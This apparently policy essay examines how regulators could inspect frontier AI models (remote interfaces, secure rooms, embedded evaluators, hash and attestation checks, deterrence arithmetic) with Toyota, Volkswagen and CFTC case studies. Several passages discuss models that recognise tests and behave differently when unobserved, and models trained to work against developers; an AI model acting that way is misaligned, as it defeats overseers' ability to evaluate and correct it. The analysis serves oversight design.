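The basic technology already works on open-weight models. Researchers can write such instructions with a software library called NNsight and run them on models hosted by the National Deep Inference Fabric, an American research service. Tlaie and Farrell cite both as signs that the technical solutions exist. Both show that the interface is practical, but neither has had to protect secret weights, so its security remains unproven. A regulator could use both tools to train its staff before it demands anything from a developer.

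### A fine-tuning service

To fine-tune a model, the regulator uploads examples and settings, and the developer uses its own machines and training software to train a separate copy that the regulator can then query. The regulator also provides test questions left out of the training examples and someone who can tell whether the training unlocked an existing ability or taught a new one.

Some developers already sell fine-tuning to customers, so developers have more experience with it than with a remote interface to model internals. Charnock and colleagues mention fine-tuning of OpenAI's GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure. A commercial service may reject dangerous training examples, so AL2 specifies unfiltered fine-tuning.

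The regulator also needs some evidence that the developer trained the model as instructed. It could add 20 invented names to the training examples, each with a random four-digit code. If the finished model can reproduce the codes, the developer must have trained it on at least that part of the examples. But a developer that spotted the invented names could train on those alone, and the check cannot show whether the developer started from the right model.

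### A secure room on the developer's premises

Inspectors work in a secure room, on machines that hold the weights and have no outside connection. They bring their own code, run it directly on the model, and take away only approved results. The developer provides the room, the machines, the serving software, and an engineer to explain the software. The regulator needs vetted staff, test questions, and analysis programs that it has already tried on an open-weight model, because inspectors cannot easily download a missing tool.

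Brundage and colleagues compare this with company mergers, where a "clean team" studies confidential data in a "clean room" and stays out of decisions where that information would create a conflict of interest. A regulator that oversees every developer has more trouble keeping its staff separate. If it sent different people to each company to avoid spreading trade secrets, it would need several times as many specialists.

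A daily limit on data exports, like the one suggested for a government site, can protect the weights, but even 10 MB is more than enough to hold the developer's most valuable design secrets. The developer will probably want to read any notes that inspectors take out, but letting it do so would reveal the regulator's findings before the regulator was ready to present them. An independent reviewer could check the notes for trade secrets instead.

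Tlaie and Farrell considered on-site work the most secure option, but in March 2025 they thought it unfeasible across borders because governments might see foreign inspectors as intruders or spies. This is an obstacle for the AI Office, since most leading developers are American. Inspectors might avoid it by working in a room at a developer's European office or data centre.

The researchers who went to OpenAI's offices to investigate the Hugging Face breach showed that outsiders can do useful work on site at short notice. They studied transcripts and could not query the main model, so we can learn little from their visit about how well white-box work would go.

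### Is the inspected model the real one?

In all these arrangements, a dishonest developer could provide a better-behaved model, watch the tests or slow them down. Several checks make cheating harder, but none prevents it entirely.

The simplest way to check that the inspected weights are the ones in use is to compare hashes. Inspectors compute the hash of the weights they examined and of the file on a server that handles customers' requests. A match does not prove that the server has loaded the file, or that most customers' requests go to that server. The hashes can also differ without any cheating, since rounding the weights to make the model cheaper to run changes the hash completely. The regulator would therefore need a register of every version in use.

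Attested hardware can link the hash to a running model. The chip contains a secret key installed by its manufacturer and computes a hash of the software it loads. The regulator sends a random number, and the chip signs it together with that hash. The regulator checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key. The random number prevents the developer from reusing an old signature. If the software also hashes the weights before loading them, the signature can cover the model too.

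The signature shows that a genuine chip loaded particular software and weights. The regulator still has to read the software to know what it does, and trust that nobody has extracted the chip's key. The signature also doesn't show where customers' requests go.

Attested chips can also run a secure enclave, a protected area that hides its data from whoever operates the machine. The enclave could hide the regulator's questions from the developer and the developer's weights from the regulator. According to Brundage and colleagues, OpenMined, an organisation that builds privacy software, tested such a system with Anthropic and UK AISI on Nvidia H100 chips, but only with small models that were not in commercial use. Brundage and colleagues reserve hardware attestation for AAL-4. A zero-knowledge proof could also show mathematically that an answer came from a registered model without revealing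 the weights, but Tlaie and Farrell thought it unclear whether this could work for the largest models.

Without special hardware, the regulator can put the same questions repeatedly to the inspected model and the public service and compare the answers. This is one way to build the "statistical model signatures" that Brundage and colleagues include in AAL-2. If one model answers yes to a question 50% of the time and the other 45%, the regulator needs about 1,600 answers from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Using many different questions would make the comparison more sensitive. But filters and system prompts can make the answers differ even when the underlying model is the same, and two models that match on ordinary questions could still differ on rare ones.

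A regulator could get stronger evidence by combining a remote interface with a secure room. The regulator would save the activations from its remote tests, choose 300 of the inputs at random afterwards, and have inspectors rerun them in the room on weights with the registered hash. If the developer had used another model for 1% of the requests, there would be a 95% chance of finding at least one mismatch too large to be caused by rounding. This check works only if the weights in the room are the right ones, so it cannot replace the hash comparison.

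The Commission can order the developer to switch off logging to keep it from watching the regulator's questions. But the regulator cannot easily prove that nobody kept a copy, because without an enclave the server has to process the questions in readable form. Switching off logging also means losing evidence that could clear the regulator's staff after a leak. The two sides could instead keep encrypted logs that can be opened only with both their keys.

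The regulator could also hold back half of its test questions until after the release. If the released model behaves much better on the questions the developer could have seen, the developer may have trained on them.

A regulator can easily measure slow service but may struggle to tell why it is slow, since recording activations slows a server anyway. At a tenth of the assumed speed, the series of hacking tests estimated earlier would take 29 days instead of three, too long for a 20-business-day evaluation, which lasts 28 calendar days. A regulator should therefore agree on a minimum speed with the developer in advance, or order one where the law allows it, as the EU regulation does.

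None of these checks would reveal a model the developer never mentioned. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can find a company's main product well controlled while missing a riskier internal model. They suggest accounting for all of a company's computing power, because a large gap in the records could point to an undisclosed training run. They admit this is technically difficult, and less demanding audits would have to rely on the company's unverified figures.

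### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators work inside a company for months and have access to some of its internal systems. Because they can follow a model from training to release, they are more likely than inspectors who visit for a week to notice a substituted file or an undisclosed version. The developer supplies the accounts, computing power and staff time. The evaluators have to know what to ask for and stay independent of the people they work with.

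In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give independent evaluators employee-level access, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Later that month, six companies signed the White House accord and agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). That commitment is weaker because an external auditor need not have employee-level access.

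Anthropic began with Accenture, a consulting company whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the evaluation and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

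Anthropic's October arrangement with METR looks more independent. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, six METR employees get access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic cannot block publication, but it can ask METR to remove information in a few predefined categories. The access excludes user data, legal matters and the models' architecture. Excluding the architecture could hinder white-box work, because interpretability researchers need to know at least which part of the network their recordings come from.

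OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine, among other things, whether training rewarded models for working against their developers and whether OpenAI would detect such behaviour. Interpretability researchers from Goodfire will analyse model internals using Goodfire's own platform. This may be the first publicly announced case of outsiders doing white-box work on a leading developer's closed models, so the results will be useful evidence for regulators.

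The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI gives the evaluators access to some of its internal resources "based on what each evaluation needs", which is narrower than an employee's access. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

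Employees may also be reluctant to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whatever the reason, the dismissals could make other employees more cautious. A regulator could partly offset this with legal protection for staff who speak to its inspectors.

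The teams are small for the amount of material they will face. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier developer, and noted that large banks have teams of resident examiners. Even six per developer would be a lot for the AI Office, since placing that many at each of five developers would take 30 of the roughly 40 staff in its safety unit.

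None of the evaluators named so far is a public body. The AI Office could appoint some of them as independent experts and use what they have learned about working inside these companies. But the Commission considers recent contracts with providers when it judges an expert's independence, so the most experienced evaluators may be harder to appoint because they have signed with OpenAI or Anthropic.

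## Symbolic power or bargaining leverage

A regulator may go for years without using its power to demand weights. People who agree about the engineering can still disagree about whether an unused power does any good. Some would say it mainly misleads the public, while others would expect it to change what developers offer and how carefully they report.

### The case that the power is symbolic

If a law lets officials demand a model's weights, voters can reasonably assume that somebody in government will examine them. If nobody there can, the law reassures people without making them safer. It also gives developers unearned credibility, because a company can truthfully announce that the regulator had full access to its model and raised no objection, even if the regulator would have missed a serious fault.

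The more often inspectors catch real faults, the more a clean inspection should reassure people. Suppose that 20 out of 100 models have a serious hidden fault and that inspectors catch 5% of such faults. They find one faulty model and pass the other 99, of which 19 are faulty. Passing therefore lowers the chance of a fault only from 20% to 19.2%. If the inspectors caught half the faults, 10 of the 90 models that passed would be faulty, or 11%.

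A symbolic power can also take the place of a useful one. Legislators who have voted for it may feel they have dealt with the problem. S. 2938, the Senate bill, contains no budget for the tests it would require. Christoph warns that the EU's rules could produce paperwork that satisfies a legal requirement but no usable safety information. If officials took a copy of weights they could not use, they would create another target for thieves and learn nothing.

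### The case that it gives leverage

Even if all of this is true, one could argue that the power to demand weights has most of its effect before anyone uses it. A developer that fears having to hand over its weights has a reason to offer something less, such as a helpful-only version of the model, recorded activations or a secure room on its premises. For most questions, a regulator would be satisfied with that.

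EU law allows this kind of bargaining. Before it requests access, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards. It can also open one before it orders the provider to reduce a risk. If the provider then offers commitments that address the risk, the Commission can make them binding and take no further action. Christoph compares this to EU competition cases in which companies offer to change their behaviour and the Commission closes the investigation without finding that they broke the law. In the most extreme case, the Office can have a model withdrawn from the market, so a provider has good reason to settle earlier.

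The power to inspect may also make companies' documents more reliable. A company has less reason to be careful with a safety report that nobody can check. If officials can run the model themselves, they are more likely to catch a false claim, and Article 101 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission fine companies for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

Supporters can add that the power helps a regulator build capacity. It is hard to persuade a finance ministry to pay for interpretability specialists who have no legal task, or to recruit them to an office that has no models worth studying. CAISI has the opposite problem, expertise without authority. According to Transformer, it seems to have tested an Anthropic model days before US export controls took the model offline, but its results apparently had little influence on the government's decision.

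UK AISI complicates this argument, because it has no legal powers either. Transformer notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety documents for recent models list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. An institute with money and good relations can evidently do much of what a legal power is supposed to allow, although the White House's request to be the first to test new models showed how quickly voluntary access can stop.

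Christoph's best evidence for leverage comes from the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. Within months of the law's main duties taking effect in August 2023, the Commission opened proceedings against X, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. None of these early cases led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph argues that platforms began to take the law more seriously, though he doesn't measure the change. The Commission had also opened cases, with a larger and more experienced staff than the AI Office has, so the example is better evidence for the leverage of a power that officials visibly use than for one they keep in reserve.

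A threat to demand the weights also has to be believable. The EU regulation requires any access the Commission requests to be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation. An office that cannot explain what it would do with the weights would have trouble justifying a demand for them, and the developer's lawyers would know this. The office also needs some specialists who can tell whether a lesser offer is good enough, though fewer than it would need for a full examination.

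### A simple inspection model

The expected penalty for a developer that breaks the rules depends heavily on the inspectors' skill. It equals p × d × F, where p is the chance that the regulator inspects the developer in a given year, d is the chance that an inspection detects an existing violation, and F is the fine.

The EU can fine a provider with an annual turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million. If the provider faces that maximum fine and a 20% chance of inspection, and inspectors detect 5% of violations, the expected penalty is 0.2 × 0.05 × €600 million, or €6 million. If they detect 50%, it is €60 million. A provider that cared only about money and could save €20 million by skipping some legally required safety work would skip it at the 5% detection rate but not at the 50% rate, although the law and the fine are the same.

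The developer acts on its own estimate of d, so a weak regulator could in principle deter violations by seeming stronger than it is. This bluff is unlikely to work for the AI Office, because newspapers have published the size of its safety unit and the developers employ many of the people who know best what interpretability can detect.

A regulator with a fixed number of specialists can inspect more often only by inspecting less thoroughly. Suppose it could either give each of five developers a brief inspection every year, which detects 5% of violations, or pick one at random each year for a thorough inspection that detects 50%. If the fine is €600 million, a developer that breaks the rules faces an expected penalty of €30 million a year under brief inspections and €60 million under thorough ones. Thorough inspection is the better choice as long as it is more than five times as likely to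 detect a violation as a brief one.

False accusations weaken the deterrent, because a developer that might be fined anyway gains less by obeying the law. If inspectors accuse an innocent developer with probability a, obeying reduces the expected penalty by only p × (d − a) × F. With d at 5% and a at 3%, the reduction is €2.4 million instead of €6 million. Appeals would correct some false accusations, but a regulator that relies on probes still needs to know their error rates.

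### Why a fine for refusing access still works

A regulator doesn't need interpretability to tell that a developer has refused to let inspectors in. Once the Commission has requested access, a developer with something to hide has to weigh the cost of letting the inspectors in against the cost of refusing. Letting them in costs d × F on average, plus c, which covers staff time, machines and the risk of a leak. Refusing costs r × R, where R is the fine for refusal and r is the chance that the Commission imposes it and the courts uphold it.

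Christoph gives the maximum fine for refusing access as 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. But Article 101 of the AI Act sets the same maximum for refusal as for breaches of the Act's other rules, which is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The table assumes a turnover of €20 billion, maximum fines, and a 90% chance that a fine for refusal stands, and it leaves out c.

| Chance of detecting a violation | Expected cost of letting inspectors in | Expected cost of refusing, at 3% | Expected cost of refusing, if the maximum were 1% |
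|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | €30 million | €540 million | €180 million |
| 50% | €300 million | €540 million | €180 million |

If the fine for refusing inspectors is set at its actual maximum, even a guilty developer does better by letting them in, however skilled they are. If the fine is 1%, a guilty developer would refuse only skilled inspectors. So as a regulator becomes more skilled, it needs a larger fine for refusal.

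The risk of a leak changes the result only if the expected loss is very large. With poor inspectors, the developer should still cooperate unless c exceeds €510 million. If a developer values exclusive control of its weights at €5 billion and sees a 2% chance that the regulator would lose a copy, that risk adds €100 million to c. At the same 2% risk, a developer that valued its weights at €50 billion would add €1 billion to c and refuse to hand over a copy, though it might well let inspectors work on its premises.

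This supports the leverage argument only in part. The fine for refusal secures access for inspectors, but if they then detect 5% of violations, the expected penalty for a violation is still €6 million. A developer could also appear to cooperate while providing slow machines or an unrepresentative version of the model, and inspectors need enough skill to notice. The Commission might also impose a fine far below the maximum on a developer that refused in good faith because it disputed the request's legality.

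### Toyota's throttle software

In 2009 and 2010, Toyota recalled nearly eight million vehicles in the United States because accelerator pedals could stick or get trapped by floor mats. Members of Congress asked whether software might also be making cars accelerate. Sensors and a computer had replaced the mechanical link between the pedal and the throttle, the valve that controls engine power.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had few people who could analyse the software. At a hearing in February 2010, a congressman asked whether it had enough technology experts to do so. Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood said that it did, and mentioned 125 engineers, some with electrical expertise, according to WardsAuto's *DOT’s LaHood Grilled by Congress on NHTSA Abilities, Toyota*. The Congressional Research Service's *Unintended Acceleration in Passenger Vehicles* put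 the number of electrical engineers at two. In March, NHTSA asked NASA for help.

Toyota also supplied so many documents that NHTSA needed the Justice Department to help sort and analyse them, as the U.S. Department of Transportation told Congress in May. This suggests that a regulator needs a good deal of capacity to use documents as well, contrary to the leverage argument's premise that it can use them without much technical capacity.

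NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) lists 33 specialists in fields from software to human factors, nearly as many people as work in the AI Office's whole safety unit. The NASA specialists had unrestricted access to the throttle system's design and source code, and also tested six cars whose owners had reported sudden acceleration.

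The software team never took custody of the code. From mid-April to mid-August 2010, its members worked in offices that Toyota controlled, first in Torrance, California, and later also at a law firm in San Jose. NASA explains in an appendix that Toyota supplied the computers to the team's specification and that the team agreed not to remove any code or design documents. The team encrypted its tools and intermediate results to protect its own methods.

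Toyota put a lot of effort into the arrangement. The two sides held four scheduled meetings a day, and Toyota's engineers in Japan worked on the team's questions while it was night in California. The team made more than 100 formal requests for information, and Toyota flew in specialists for a week or two at a time to answer them. An AI regulator working in a developer's secure room would need similar help, and should probably ask for it in the request for access.

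The team ran several programs that search code for likely errors, and their warnings overlapped very little. For some functions, it also used model checking, in which software explores every possible sequence of events in a simplified model of the program. NASA examined more than 280,000 lines of code and found no path by which the software could open the throttle wide without leaving a trace. It stressed that its failure to find proof of this "does not mean it could not occur".

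LaHood's summary was much less careful. In a February 2011 announcement, since reposted by the U.S. Department of Transportation (2019), he said that "the verdict is in" and that there was "no electronic-based cause" for high-speed acceleration in Toyotas. This is good evidence for the symbolism argument, because even a capable, well-staffed inspection produced only a limited finding, and a politician presented it in the same announcement as clearing Toyota's electronics.

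Lawyers suing Toyota then hired Michael Barr, an expert in the software that runs inside machines. According to *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (Barr, 2013), he led seven engineers in reviewing the code, starting in January 2012. They had about 18 months to study it in a secure room in Maryland, compared with four months for NASA's software team. In the slides for his testimony, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, Barr claimed that the code contained bugs that could cause sudden acceleration.

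His claims about what NASA did not know are more useful to other regulators. Toyota had told NASA that the program used 41% of its 4,096-byte stack, the area of memory where a running program keeps temporary values. Barr calculated at least 94%, which would leave about 250 bytes spare instead of 2,400. If the stack overflows, it can overwrite other data. He also says that NASA wrongly believed the main processor's memory had hardware protection against errors, and that NASA never received the code for a second chip that monitored the main processor. Toyota did not have that code either, because a supplier had written it.

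Barr was working for one side in a lawsuit, and he acknowledged he could not identify the specific defect with certainty. An Oklahoma jury found against Toyota in 2013, but a verdict does not settle an engineering question, and his explanation of the crash has drawn technical criticism. His account is still a useful warning that access can look complete when it isn't. An AI regulator that had the weights but relied on the developer's description of the filters and monitoring software could make the same kind of mistake.

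The National Research Council's *The Safety Promise and Challenge of Automotive Electronics* was less critical of NHTSA, concluding that the agency was justified in closing its investigation, partly because of evidence from complaints and from crashed cars' data recorders. But it found it "troubling" that NHTSA could not answer questions about electronics convincingly without NASA. Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a firm critical of the investigation, complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for independent experts to work out how the two agencies had reached their conclusions.

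The committee's chair, Louis Lanzerotti, called it "unrealistic" to expect NHTSA to employ every specialist it might need in a field that changes constantly, according to HuffPost's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Needs More Electronics Expertise, Report Says*. The committee's report recommended a standing advisory committee of electronics experts. Similarly, the European Commission may keep a standing list of independent experts and appoint people from it without a new selection procedure. If that list exists before a dispute begins, the AI Office could start about as quickly as NASA, which took around six weeks from approving the project to studying the code.

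Toyota's fines fit the inspection model well. In 2010 it paid $48.8 million in penalties, all over the timing of recalls. In one case it waited more than four months to report the sticking pedals, although the law allowed five business days. NHTSA could prove that with dates and correspondence. The examination of the code led to no fine, which could mean that the code was sound or that the inspectors missed something.

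A frontier model's weights are harder to inspect than Toyota's software was. Engineers wrote that software line by line, so NASA could follow its logic, compare it with coding standards and ask the people who wrote it what a function was for. A model's weights come from training, and the developer's own engineers often can't explain them. Researchers can formally verify some properties of small neural networks, but not of a frontier model. A developer may also replace a model within weeks, whereas the 2005 Camry's software stayed the same while NASA studied it.

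Borrowing expertise would also be harder. NASA had spent decades checking software for spacecraft, and it did not depend on car companies for work. No public body has a comparable number of experts on the internals of frontier models. UK AISI probably comes closest, but it belongs to a government outside the EU and relies on developers' goodwill for its own access. Most other specialists work for developers or for small organisations under contract to them.

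The AI regulator has one advantage over NHTSA, which had to prove that a defect existed and posed an unreasonable risk. According to the National Research Council, NHTSA did not regard proving systems safe as part of its mission. The AI Act requires providers of the riskiest models to evaluate them, so the Commission could find a provider's testing inadequate without first identifying a flaw in the model.

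### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests because their software detected the tests and reduced emissions during them. In 2013, engineers from West Virginia University drove three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment, in a study commissioned by the nonprofit International Council on Clean Transportation. Without access to the cars' source code, they found that the two Volkswagens emitted many times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, up to about 35 times for one of them.

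Their results did not explain the excess, and for over a year Volkswagen attributed it to technical problems. It recalled cars for a software update, but California's regulators tested them again and still found high emissions. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, after Californian and federal officials made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an adequate explanation. In its notice of violation that month, the US Environmental Protection Agency described software that detected tests using signals such as the car's speed, the air pressure and the position of the steering wheel, which nobody turns while a car is tested on rollers.

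The code became more useful after the road tests had shown where to look. In 2017, the security researcher Moritz Contag and colleagues published an analysis of about 900 versions of diesel engine software. They worked out how the cars recognised a test, and found a possible cheating function in more than 400 versions. Testing that many versions on the road would have been far more expensive. This suggests that access to the internals may be most valuable to regulators for explaining a known problem and finding out how widespread it is.

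The Volkswagen case also complicates the claim that companies write honest documents when regulators have the power to inspect. American law already required Volkswagen to disclose software that changed how the emissions controls worked, but the company left the cheating function out of its applications. Officials had to find the discrepancy by testing before they could use their power over approvals. That power gave them strong leverage because Volkswagen could not sell the new cars without approval. The AI Act does not require approval before a provider releases a general-purpose model, so the AI Office has no equally simple way to hold up sales until the provider explains a discrepancy.

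Outside testing also works fairly well for AI, and it doesn't require the weights. A regulator can open an ordinary customer account without identifying itself, give the public model tasks that resemble real work, and compare the model's behaviour with the results of the official evaluation. With the developer's records of real use, the regulator could also check whether the model misbehaves more often when nobody seems to be testing it, although it would have to protect users' privacy.

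But nitrogen oxides are easy to measure, and the law set a limit for them. No comparable instrument exists for deception, and an outside tester could easily miss a dangerous behaviour that occurs once in a million conversations. The explanation would also be harder to find. Volkswagen's cars recognised a test through conditions that a programmer had written, so researchers could point to them. A model might learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, and the mechanism may be spread over millions of weights. A steering experiment would be much less conclusive than a few lines of code, and showing that anyone at the company had meant to cheat would be harder too.

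### Trading firms' source code

In late 2015, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, proposed that firms using automated trading keep a repository of their source code and make it available to officials on request, like other business records. The CFTC could already obtain code with a subpoena, a formal legal demand, but the proposal would have given it access without one, even before it had a particular case to investigate.

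Trading firms objected that their code was their most valuable secret and that a government agency might fail to protect it. J. Christopher Giancarlo, a CFTC commissioner, argued that the agency should need a subpoena to demand the code. In 2016 the CFTC offered a compromise that required the commissioners to approve each demand, either by subpoena or by a procedure called a special call, but this did not satisfy the opponents. Giancarlo became chairman the following year, and in 2020 the CFTC withdrew the whole proposal and later adopted more general principles for exchanges.

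The withdrawal is a problem for the leverage argument, because the proposal's safeguards against malfunctioning trading software were lost too. Firms also objected to other parts of the proposal, such as new registration requirements, so the dispute over source code was not the only reason it failed. But a regulator that asks for a power it would seldom use can lose more useful rules as well. Legislators could reduce this risk by putting access to weights in a separate provision of an AI law, or by making inspection on the developer's premises the normal method and allowing custody only with special approval.

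The CFTC's experience also supports keeping a power that is slow to use. The agency could still subpoena code when it had grounds to investigate a firm. Its opponents mostly accepted this but resisted routine access without suspicion. A similar rule for weights would let a regulator demand deep access after an incident or a suspicious test result, but would make random inspections difficult. In the inspection model, that would lower p for any developer that had not yet attracted attention.

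Political resistance to an AI regulator may take a different form. The EU's power over weights is already in force. Software companies objected to it in 2026 on grounds similar to those of the trading firms, but it was not removed. Since most leading developers are American, a formal demand for weights could instead lead to a court case or pressure from Washington. An AI regulator would also deal with far fewer companies than the CFTC, so it could negotiate a separate arrangement with each.

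The technical comparison between weights and trading code is weaker than it first appears. Specialists can read trading code, and it can reveal what a firm intended its software to do, even if officials need market data to see how it behaved. Weights reveal much less when read, so officials have to run them. Stolen weights may also be more dangerous, because a thief might use a frontier model to attack other people, whereas the theft of trading code mainly harms its owner. This makes the security objection stronger for weights than it was for trading code, but it applies mainly to regulators keeping a copy, which they may not need for access. NASA's engineers had unrestricted access to Toyota's software for four months without the code ever leaving Toyota's offices.
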